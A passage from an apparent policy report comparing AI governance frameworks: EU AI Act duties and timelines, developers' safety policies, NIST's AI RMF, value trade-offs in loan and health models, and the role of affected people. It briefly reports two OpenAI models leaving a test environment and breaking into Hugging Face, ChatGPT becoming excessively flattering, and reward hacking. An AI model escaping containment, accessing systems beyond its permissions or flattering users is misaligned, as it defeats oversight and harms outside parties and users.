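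But Article 26 applies to the deployer and requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The managers' order removed that authority, an organisational failure that no test of the model would reveal, so the council would probably be in breach.

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although lawmakers allowed exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

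Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, which is similar to the one that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 17*, lists thirteen elements, including testing procedures, data management, incident reporting and an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The provider must document the system in written policies, procedures and instructions, in proportion to the size of its organisation. A bank that built its own loan model would have less new work to do, because complying with existing EU rules on financial institutions' governance counts as meeting every element except risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reporting.

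A provider needs a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system. Minimize Regret's blog post *AI Act Article 17* (2024) explains that the assessment covers the quality management system and the technical documentation, and that either the provider or a notified body carries it out. A notified body is an outside organisation that a government has approved to do these assessments. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the quality system and the documentation, then keeps the quality system under surveillance.

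For most Annex III uses, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, and AI in regulated products generally goes through the product's existing checks. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. On a bank's loan model, the mark is therefore usually the vendor's own assurance.

National authorities can check afterwards by demanding the documentation and logs. A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

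### When the EU duties apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties were due to start. The delay is 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the current dates.

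| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties, and enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but providers had until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of older content generators |
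| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

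That first standard covers quality management. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes how the draft turned Article 17 into controls an organisation can implement and audit. The presumption takes effect only when the EU's Official Journal cites the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't carry the presumption, so certification may help a company prepare for the Act but doesn't establish that the company complies.

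The amendments left the core of Articles 9, 14 and 17 in place. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only give Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. People who want stronger protection could also object to the delay, because it lets a vendor sell a credit-scoring model in the EU until December 2027 without an Article 9 risk management system. Data-protection and anti-discrimination laws still apply.

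### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for its provider to assess each one, so the EU regulates the model itself. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that every provider has to document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models also have to address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the Commission can designate models below that threshold.

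The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet these duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most advanced models. A company that signs the safety and security chapter writes a safety framework, defines in advance the criteria for accepting a risk, evaluates its model against them and reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company still chooses the criteria, but it has to justify them to the regulator.

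Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. But signing doesn't create a presumption of compliance. According to European Parliament Research, only harmonised standards can do that, and as of October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any for general-purpose models.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate a model and, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, demand access to source code. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request mitigation measures. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models,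 block market access* that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and use its formal powers when those aren't enough. This approach makes sense where the provider knows far more about its model than the regulator does, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much the regulator is getting providers to change.

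The regulator's capacity is limited too. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Enforcing the high-risk duties will fall mostly to national authorities, but according to the same article, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance by March 2026, although the deadline had been August 2025.

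### Developers' own safety policies

Several AI companies have written policies for the most extreme risks of their own models. The policies rely on capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might become able to do. Once a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to have stronger safeguards in place, such as filters against misuse or better protection against model theft.

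Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic commits to maintaining safeguards, including filters, access controls and continual testing for ways around them.

Another threshold, for the automation of AI research, can require considerable judgment. Anthropic will treat it as met "if we determine" that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI progress has dramatically accelerated for reasons that probably relate to automation. Dramatic acceleration means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If computing power and the efficiency of its use each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and two years'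 progress in one would be a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9). Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubled pace, and well-informed people could easily disagree about that.

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0, released in February, dropped that commitment (Anthropic, 2026). The policy now separates the company's own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but every developer can make it about the others, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic writes that the situation has not yet arisen.

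The new version also introduced regular risk reports, and for highly capable models it requires review by at least one disinterested outside expert or organisation. That gives outsiders more to examine than a bare statement that a model is safe. But Anthropic can revise the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A revision can be an improvement, since early thresholds were often vague, but readers have to compare versions to find out whether the company has made a test easier to pass.

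OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds: High, for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for those that could create unprecedented new ones. A model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. The *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development if the model reaches Critical. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

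In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from its own tests and expert assessments. This counts in favour of the policy, since OpenAI applied its most serious category to its own product and told the public quickly. However, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical thresholds. A company that reaches such a threshold without a detailed plan has to decide which safeguards are "sufficient" while preparing a launch.

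Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company runs early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. When a model does reach a level, the company writes a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body decides whether the case is good enough for release.

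All three companies decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate. This is practical because they have the best access to their models and often the most expertise, but they also lose money if the decision delays a release. A voluntary policy relies on the developer's willingness to withhold a model that shows signs of trouble. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on developers being "willing (or required)" to do this.

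A breach of one of these policies has no automatic legal penalty, and Anthropic (2026) describes its own as voluntary. But the law is starting to address some of the same subjects. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and Anthropic addresses that law in a separate compliance document. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice similarly commit to having a framework that the AI Office can examine.

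### Shared vocabulary from the OECD and Singapore

The OECD and Singapore frameworks have influenced how organisations and governments talk about AI risk. The OECD's principles, first adopted in 2019, cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Much of this list reappears in NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, also from 2019, is more practical. It distinguishes between a human "in the loop", who makes the final decision, a human "over the loop", who monitors the system and can step in, and a human "out of the loop", who has no way to override it. An organisation chooses between them according to how likely and severe the harm is. The housing council would have gone from a human in the loop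 to a human out of it, and these terms would have made the change easier to notice. Singapore has since published frameworks for generative AI and for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

### Duties on processes and documents

These frameworks mostly regulate what an organisation does and writes down, and only occasionally what happens to the people its systems affect. Neither the thirteen elements in Article 17 nor the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 set a maximum rate of wrongful refusals. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish reports and plans, but the company describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals, not "hard commitments".

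The EU AI Act has the most exceptions. A company that sells a banned system breaks the law however good its paperwork is, and so does a deployer that acts on a biometric match without the two required confirmations. But the Act's performance requirements are still general. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and leaves the provider to declare the level in the instructions.

Lawmakers probably could not have avoided this entirely. Like NIST, they were writing for too many uses to set a single limit, and it is easier for an auditor to check whether a company ran a test than to predict whether its system will hurt someone next year. Good processes also find problems, as the bank's fairness test did.

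But how strict a process is depends on the limits the organisation sets. If the loan model's vendor decides before testing to tolerate a gap of 20 percentage points, the model passes with its gap of 18. The vendor can file the result, declare that the model conforms and sell it, even though it will turn away a quarter of the reliable borrowers in one group. From December 2027 an EU authority could reject the 20-point limit as inappropriate for a lending model, but only if it asks to see the file.

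## Do the frameworks say whose values an AI system should serve?

The frameworks mostly don't say whose values an AI system should serve. They name qualities that almost everyone wants, such as safety, fairness and transparency, and leave each organisation to decide which matters more when they conflict. NIST's AI RMF comes closest to an answer in its description of GOVERN, the function for policies and roles, which connects the technical side of AI work to "organizational values and principles". The organisation's leaders choose those values.

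### What NIST ranks and what it leaves open

NIST does set a few priorities. In its chapter on the seven characteristics, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the rest and calls for the most urgent attention to risks of serious injury or death. It also describes some combinations as undesirable, such as a secure but unfair system or an accurate but opaque one. These statements rule out some bad systems, but they don't help the hypothetical bank much, because its loan model is unlikely to injure anyone and it has to choose between versions that are each somewhat accurate and somewhat fair.

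MAP 1.3 reads: "The organization's mission and relevant goals for AI technology are understood and documented." Under MAP 1.4, the organisation defines the system's business value. Both are sensible, since a team that doesn't know what its employer wants will probably build the wrong thing. But the bank can complete them by writing "profitable lending" and "fewer defaults", without asking whether these aims are good for applicants. The bank considers applicants mainly under MAP 1.1 and MAP 5, which cover how the system could affect them. NIST treats them there as people affected by the bank's aims rather than people who might help set them.

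Under MAP 1.6 of NIST's framework, an organisation can turn a value into a design requirement, such as "the system shall respect the privacy of its users". The organisation elicits these requirements from "relevant AI actors", a term NIST takes from the OECD, which defines AI actors as those who play an active role in a system's lifecycle. Someone refused a loan hardly plays an active role, but NIST does list affected people in an appendix, so a bank could interpret the term broadly and ask them. The privacy example is also narrow, because the users of a loan model are the loan officers, not the applicants.

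NIST advises organisations to include AI in their existing enterprise risk management. Avanade, a technology consultancy that annotated NIST's first draft, warned that such programmes exist to find risks to the enterprise and would probably leave out effects on people and society. It gave the example of a loan algorithm that rejects people from one postcode more often than people elsewhere with nearly the same finances. Avanade's reviewer called this a known flaw that needs fixing, but not a risk to the lender. The objection is weaker where a regulator can fine the lender, because the flaw is then a risk to the lender too.

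The EU AI Act is more explicit about whose interests count, since Article 9 covers people's fundamental rights as well as their health and safety. Its bans also settle a few conflicts of values, but for a lawful system such as the loan model, the provider is still the first to judge how such conflicts should be resolved.

### A proposed principle on human values

NIST's first draft, from March 2022, gave values a more prominent place. Alongside technical and socio-technical characteristics, it had a class of "guiding principles", which NIST defined as broader societal norms and values. The principles were fairness, accountability and transparency.

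The Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Oxford, proposed a fourth principle, "Alignment with Human Values and Intentions", in *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (Schuett and Anderljung, 2022). It argued that AI systems frequently find ways to maximise their reward that their designers did not intend, and that NIST could encourage work on the problem by acknowledging it. It conceded that organisations could act most easily on the intentions of a system's users or operators, and that human values would be harder to put into practice.

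That admission matters because the easier half of the principle wouldn't protect applicants. A bank that aligned its model with its operators' intentions would only be making the model do what the bank wants.

NIST didn't adopt the proposal. By the second draft, in August 2022, it had removed the class of guiding principles and turned fairness, accountability and transparency into characteristics of a trustworthy system, as the copy annotated by Avanade (2022) shows. The final version keeps this arrangement, and alignment with human values is not among its seven characteristics. In the first draft, the chapter on trustworthiness had also included whether a system's outputs are "aligned with societal values" among the socio-technical characteristics, and had acknowledged that there is "no objective standard for ethical values". Neither statement is in the final chapter, which keeps the milder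 remark that perceptions of fairness differ among cultures.

The second draft also had a table matching NIST's terms with those of other frameworks. It placed the OECD's "human values" beside NIST's "privacy-enhanced". CRA-I and CCC, two US computing-research bodies, found the table helpful but objected that these two terms don't really match. They were right, since privacy is only one of the things people value.

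### Two settings for a loan model

Suppose the vendor improves the bank's loan model and offers two settings for it that produce the same number of defaults. In one year, 10,000 of the bank's applicants would repay a loan, 9,000 from a majority group and 1,000 from a minority.

| Creditworthy applicants wrongly refused | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority group (9,000) | 720 (8%) | 900 (10%) |
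| Minority group (1,000) | 160 (16%) | 100 (10%) |
| Total (10,000) | 880 (8.8%) | 1,000 (10%) |

Setting B gives reliable applicants the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to, but it wrongly refuses 120 more people than setting A. If the bank moves from A to B, it spares 60 minority applicants and refuses 180 more majority applicants.

Someone who counts every wrongful refusal equally should choose A. A supporter of B could argue that a refusal does more than three times as much harm to a minority applicant as to other applicants, perhaps because other lenders are also likely to refuse that person. They could also argue that unequal treatment is wrong in itself, even if equal treatment means more refusals in total. People have long disagreed about such questions, and more testing of the model won't settle them.

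Now suppose the bank's written risk tolerance allows wrongful refusals of up to 10% overall and a gap of up to 10 percentage points between groups. Both settings pass, so the bank can choose either and document that it evaluated fairness and stayed within its tolerance. With an overall limit of 9%, only A would pass, and with a maximum gap of 5 points, only B would. The bank therefore makes the moral choice when it sets its limits, possibly without noticing, and a manager who already prefers one setting can propose limits that favour it. Anti-discrimination law may rule out one setting, but an auditor who checks only for conformity with the framework can't say which is right.

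The framework is still of some use here. NIST writes that measurement provides "a traceable basis to inform management decisions" about trade-offs. Without the table, nobody at the bank would know that equal refusal rates mean 120 more wrongful refusals.

### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

In the loan example, the bank at least measures something it cares about. In other cases, the harm begins with what an organisation trains a model to predict. In the best-known case, which Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019, a US healthcare model underestimated the needs of Black patients.

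Health systems used the model to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which provide extra care to people with complex medical needs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that these programmes have limited places, so the score has to identify the patients who would benefit most. The model's designers had it predict each patient's future medical spending. Sicker people usually cost more, but a patient with less access to doctors will cost less than an equally ill patient with more access, and so get a lower score. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that Black patients were less likely to get a place than white patients with the same level of need.

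The model predicted costs, as its designers intended, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports that it did so equally well for Black and white patients. A fairness test that compared its accuracy between the groups could therefore have found nothing wrong. But Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a result that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites.

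The study examined one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes the researchers' caution that their findings might not apply to other implementations. But using cost as a stand-in for need was common. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* reports that such algorithms create disparities in decisions about tens of millions of patients.

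The AI RMF gives a careful hospital a good opportunity to catch the error, provided that someone states the model's aim precisely and takes construct validation seriously. MAP 2.3 includes this step, which means checking that a measure captures the concept it stands for. If the hospital had written "medical need" as the concept, a competent reviewer should have asked whether equally sick people cost the same. NIST also warns that metrics may reflect factors unrelated to the underlying impact. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the model, because cost is a reliable measure of how much healthcare people use. That seems right if the hospital's stated aim is to predict use.

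This case is easier than the choice between the two loan settings. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a more direct measure of medical need could improve both accuracy and equity. A hospital that wanted to help its sickest patients should therefore have welcomed the change, whatever its views on racial equality. An organisation can correct this kind of mistake without first ranking its values, but it needs to know what it is trying to achieve.

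### Methods that start from values

IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, gives design teams a procedure for working directly with values. The team first describes how the system will operate and whom it will affect. It then elicits values from these stakeholders by asking questions such as what benefits and harms they expect and what duties the system's makers have towards them. The team ranks the values, turns the important ones into requirements that engineers can build and test, and treats possible violations of these requirements as risks to reduce through design. It keeps records so that a reader can trace each requirement back to the value behind it.

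For the loan model, the value "equal treatment" might become a requirement that rates of wrongful refusal differ by no more than two percentage points. Setting A would then fail that requirement, and the file would record why. This improves on MAP 1.6, under which the bank can write down a requirement without saying where it came from. But the ranking is still the hard part, because majority applicants have a reason to prefer A, minority applicants have a reason to prefer B, and the standard has no formula for choosing between them.

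The "hourglass" model deals with the same problem at the level of the whole organisation. Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022), in *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, developed it with companies and tested it with a large Finnish financial firm. Laws, ethical guidelines and stakeholder pressure are at the top of the hourglass, individual AI systems are at the bottom, and the organisation is the narrow middle, where people have to translate these general demands into working practices.

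The organisational layer has two parts, strategic alignment and value alignment. Strategic alignment means that the organisation's use of AI fits its strategy. Value alignment means that management states its values and AI ethics and ensures that its AI systems comply with them. Management also decides which risks to tolerate and considers how its systems affect different groups. Mäntymäki and colleagues want organisations to spell out their risk tolerance because ethical questions are rarely clear-cut and values such as efficiency and privacy can conflict.

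If the bank used this model well, its executives would have to state, before anyone saw the results for settings A and B, whether they cared more about total refusals or equal treatment. That would make it harder to choose limits to fit a preferred answer. But executives would still be the ones stating the values, and although outside norms and stakeholder pressure influence them, a bank could satisfy this part of the model with values that its applicants reject. The model's "value alignment" is therefore closest to what executives usually mean by the phrase.

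### Objectives, information and principals

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) helps show what these methods miss. It starts from an economic model in which one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent. Shareholders, for instance, delegate running a company to its managers, who may want different things or know things the shareholders can't check. LaCroix treats an AI system as the agent and argues that misalignment can arise in three ways.

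- Objectives: the system pursues a poor stand-in for the real goal. LaCroix's example is predictive policing, where models learn from arrest records. These partly reflect where police already patrol, so the model sends more officers to the same neighbourhoods, who make more arrests there.
- Information: people can't see what the system is doing or verify that it has done what they wanted.
- Principals: people want different things from the system, and it serves some of them at the expense of others.

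An organisation can fix one of these problems and still have the others. A hospital that replaces cost with a better measure of illness improves the objective, but patients may still have no way to check their scores, and they may still disagree with the hospital about who should get the limited places.

LaCroix thinks it is impossible to align a system with "the values of humanity" in any detailed sense. The more people one includes, the fewer specific preferences they all share, until only abstractions such as justice and welfare remain. These are too general for an engineer to build from. LaCroix would therefore ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. The difficulty should grow as models become more general and reach more people. A model that predicts protein shapes has a narrow goal that few people dispute, while a general-purpose model has to serve users whose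 interests and norms conflict. LaCroix presents this as a structural claim, not a theorem, and supports it mainly with examples.

LaCroix seems to go too far in claiming that, for sufficiently complex objectives, it is impossible in principle to measure how misaligned a system is. Nobody can measure medical need perfectly, but Obermeyer and colleagues found a large gap by using a more direct measure than cost, which shows that an imperfect measurement can still reveal that something has gone badly wrong.

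Much of the AI RMF concerns information, including its many provisions on testing, documentation and transparency. Several MAP subcategories concern objectives. NIST offers much less on conflicts between principals, which is the problem the bank faces with settings A and B.

One possible answer is to seek agreement on a fair decision procedure instead of on values. LaCroix accepts that this can reduce conflict over who has authority. But people who agree on a procedure can still choose a bad stand-in for their goal, and those with more power, expertise or information will probably have more influence over the outcome.

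### How technical staff handle values

If an organisation doesn't settle these questions, its technical staff will often do so through their choices of data, targets and error rates. For *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML*, Mothilal, Guha and Ahmed (2024) interviewed 22 data scientists, engineers and other technical practitioners in mid-2023, who worked in 10 countries and seven fields, including finance and public health. They took steps to use machine learning responsibly, but did not systematically document how they translated abstract values into technical decisions. They also tended to separate this work from the question of whether machine learning was suitable for the task.

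The participants were probably not unusually careless, because the researchers excluded anyone who wanted to do responsible machine learning but wasn't yet doing it. But the sample was small, and the researchers recruited partly through participants' contacts. They also spoke only to people with technical duties, so managers may have kept records of values that the participants never saw. Those records would then have had little influence on the people building the systems, which would also be a problem.

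Technical research on alignment doesn't offer much help. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that most don't define values. The papers rely heavily on preferences instead, such as which of two answers a person likes better. Preferences can be a poor guide to what serves people, as OpenAI discovered in 2025 when an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The sample probably exaggerates the reliance on preferences, because Smart and colleagues began with four well-known papers about training models on human feedback and then collected work that cited them. The sampling is less likely to explain the missing definitions, since all 94 papers treat values as a central subject.

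### What a general framework can settle

NIST has a good defence against much of this criticism, because different sectors and societies have legitimate reasons to rank values differently. A technical agency has no obvious authority to decide how to weigh wrongful refusals in one group against those in another. If it did, the next government could change that decision, much as the White House has already ordered changes to the AI RMF.

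Stating a trade-off openly is also progress. Developers often train models to make as few errors as possible overall, which favours something like setting A. If nobody compares the groups, the bank may adopt that setting without realising it had a choice. An organisation that follows the AI RMF carefully is more likely to notice the choice.

This defence explains why NIST doesn't choose between A and B, but not why the bank can choose without recording its reasons. NIST writes that organisations should resolve trade-offs in a "transparent and appropriately justifiable" way, but it doesn't specify who should be able to see the justification. None of the 72 subcategories calls for a record of how the organisation resolved a trade-off. NIST could add such a subcategory without favouring any particular values. The bank's entry might read: "We chose setting A over setting B. A wrongly refuses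 120 fewer people in total but 60 more from the minority group. The chief risk officer made the decision." A hospital or a housing council could write a similar entry.

The defence is also weaker against a call for minimum standards than against a call for a complete ranking of values. EU lawmakers banned social scoring in every sector and in 27 countries without having to rank privacy against accuracy. They had a democratic mandate that NIST lacks, and their bans are legally binding. But NIST has set a minimum of its own by saying that deployment should stop where severe harm is already occurring. That minimum applies to hospitals and banks alike, so the need to cover every sector doesn't by itself prevent NIST from setting other limits.

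## How much say do the frameworks give to the people affected?

The main frameworks let affected people receive information, comment and complain, but none lets them decide. An organisation can follow any of these frameworks, listen to everyone its system might harm, and still do what it had already planned.

### Four degrees of influence

A hypothetical bank can choose between two settings for its loan model. Setting A wrongly refuses fewer people in total, and setting B treats the majority and minority groups equally. The bank can involve applicants in the choice to different degrees.

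- Informing: the bank tells applicants that it uses a model and has chosen setting A.
- Consulting: the bank asks applicants which setting they prefer, considers the answers and decides alone.
- Deciding jointly: applicants' representatives hold, say, half the votes on the committee that chooses.
- Holding a veto: the representatives can block a setting but can't make the bank adopt another.

The differences matter when applicants and executives disagree. If applicants want B and executives want A, the bank can adopt A after informing or consulting the applicants, but not if the applicants hold half the votes or a veto. A veto isn't always worth more than a vote, though, because the bank could respond by keeping its old lending rules, which might be worse for applicants than either setting.

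An appeal can change one decision without changing the system. Under Setting A, the bank wrongly refuses 160 reliable minority applicants a year. Even if all of them appealed and won, the bank could keep the same setting the next year.

| Framework | Informing | Consulting | Joint decision or veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Tell affected communities about incidents and errors | Collect outside feedback, and consult affected communities as far as the organisation's risk tolerance requires | None |
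| ISO/IEC 42001 | Work out what information the organisation owes to interested parties | Identify their requirements, without necessarily asking them | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Tell people that a system is involved in a decision about them | Optional | None |
| Developers' safety policies | Publish reports on risks | Outside experts may review, but affected people have no set role | None |
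| OECD and Singapore frameworks | Give people enough information to challenge an output | Voluntary feedback channels | None |

### Affected people in the AI RMF

NIST counts affected people as "AI actors" in the AI RMF. The framework's appendix lists them under "Additional AI actors", apart from those who build, run and oversee systems. It also includes "members of impacted communities" among the people who carry out design tasks, along with data scientists and product managers. A bank that invited a refused applicant onto its design team would therefore be doing something NIST had in mind.

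NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) mainly treats affected people as a source of information. *Audience* (2023), its chapter on who should use the framework, defines the primary audience as the people who build, deploy and manage AI systems. It puts affected people in a separate audience that "informs the primary audience", along with trade associations, researchers and advocacy groups. The chapter says this second audience can "designate boundaries for AI operation", which sounds like a power to forbid things, but none of the framework's 72 subcategories gives affected people a way to use it.

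The subcategories on outside feedback let the organisation largely decide whom it consults and which feedback it uses. GOVERN 5.1 calls for policies to "collect, consider, prioritize, and integrate" feedback from people outside the team that developed or deployed the system. Those people can still work for the organisation, so the bank could ask its own branch managers. GOVERN 5.2 covers mechanisms for building "adjudicated feedback from relevant AI actors" into the system. Applicants will disagree with one another, so someone has to adjudicate. NIST doesn't specify who, and in practice it will probably be the bank. MAP 5.2 calls for staff and practices to support regular engagement, again with "relevant" AI actors, and the bank decides who is relevant.

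Under MEASURE 1.3, an organisation consults affected communities in support of its assessments "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". The more harm to those communities it is willing to accept, the less it has to consult them. The bank's fairness test, for example, found a gap of about 18 percentage points between two groups. A tolerance of 10 points would give the bank a reason to consult, but with a tolerance of 20 it could conclude that consultation isn't necessary and still claim to have met the subcategory.

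The clause is also circular. Applicants may know about harms that the bank's tests can't detect, for instance that people it refuses often turn to payday lenders. The bank needs that knowledge to judge the risk, but it uses its own judgment of the risk to decide whether to ask applicants.

In its 2022 comments on the framework's second draft, the ACLU, a US civil liberties organisation, asked NIST to address competing incentives, including those of organisations that want profits and those of societies with "differential tolerance of risk". MEASURE 1.3 refers only to the organisation's risk tolerance.

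The clause has a sensible purpose, because a film recommender doesn't need a public hearing. NIST could have served that purpose by tying consultation to how badly a system could hurt people. It comes closer to this in its introduction to the MAP function, where it writes that engagement may vary with the system's risk level, the makeup of the internal team and the organisation's policies.

Affected people have a clearer role after launch. MEASURE 3.3 calls for processes through which "end users and impacted communities" can report problems and appeal outcomes, and for the organisation to build these into its evaluation metrics. MANAGE 4.3 calls for the organisation to communicate incidents and errors to affected communities. Neither subcategory mentions risk tolerance. Both are useful, but by the time they apply, the bank has bought the model and trained its staff, so a complaint that the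 whole project was a mistake is unlikely to succeed.

The Playbook, the framework's online companion, is better on timing because it recommends engaging outsiders from the very beginning of commissioning and suggests they can help answer whether to pursue a project at all. It also warns that consultation may lead to "participation washing", a show of involvement that has no influence. As a safeguard, NIST's *Measure* chapter recommends evaluating whether outsiders' feedback improves the organisation's view of its risks and its decisions about them. The Playbook also suggests opt-out mechanisms, which are optional like the rest of this guidance. An applicant who could insist on a human decision would have something like a veto, but only over the bank's use of the model in their own case.

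### If NIST removes the diversity language

The White House has told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. Removing only those words would not change the provisions on consultation, since GOVERN 5, MAP 5.2, MEASURE 1.3 and MEASURE 3.3 don't use them. The subcategories that do, GOVERN 3.1 and MAP 1.2, concern the organisation's own team and the specialists who work with it.

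Removing team makeup from the framework would still have an indirect effect. NIST lets the makeup of the internal team influence how much an organisation engages with outsiders, so a team that includes people from the affected groups can partly stand in for consultation. With team makeup removed and consultation still dependent on risk tolerance, a bank could finish its assessment without anything in the numbered list prompting it to hear from someone like a group B applicant.

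A broader edit could also change the Playbook. Its entry for GOVERN 5.1 advises organisations to check that they consider feedback from all intended users, including "historically excluded populations", people with disabilities and older people. Without that advice, an organisation could rely on an online survey for feedback, which would tend to leave out people with poor internet access.

### Interested parties in ISO/IEC 42001

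ISO's management standards define an interested party as a person or organisation that can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or perceive itself to be affected. This definition covers the bank's applicants, including those who only believe that the model treated them badly.

The duties that go with it are much narrower. An organisation has to determine which interested parties are relevant to its AI management system, what they require, and which of those requirements it will address. The bank could list "applicants" as an interested party and "fair and accurate decisions" as their requirement without speaking to any applicants. It could also record a requirement and decide not to address it. An auditor would check that the bank had done this analysis, but would have no basis in the standard for insisting on interviews.

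One of ISO/IEC 42001's 38 controls calls for organisations to give interested parties a way to report adverse impacts. A company that omits this control must justify the omission in its statement of applicability, which makes the standard slightly firmer than the AI RMF on this point. IEEE 7000, a design standard that starts from stakeholders' values, goes further by making consultation with stakeholders part of its procedure, although the design team still ranks the values.

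### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

*Article 27* of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for almost all the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. It also covers any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The housing council and the bank would both have to do an assessment. An ordinary private employer that sorts CVs with AI would not, even though the Act classes that use as high-risk.

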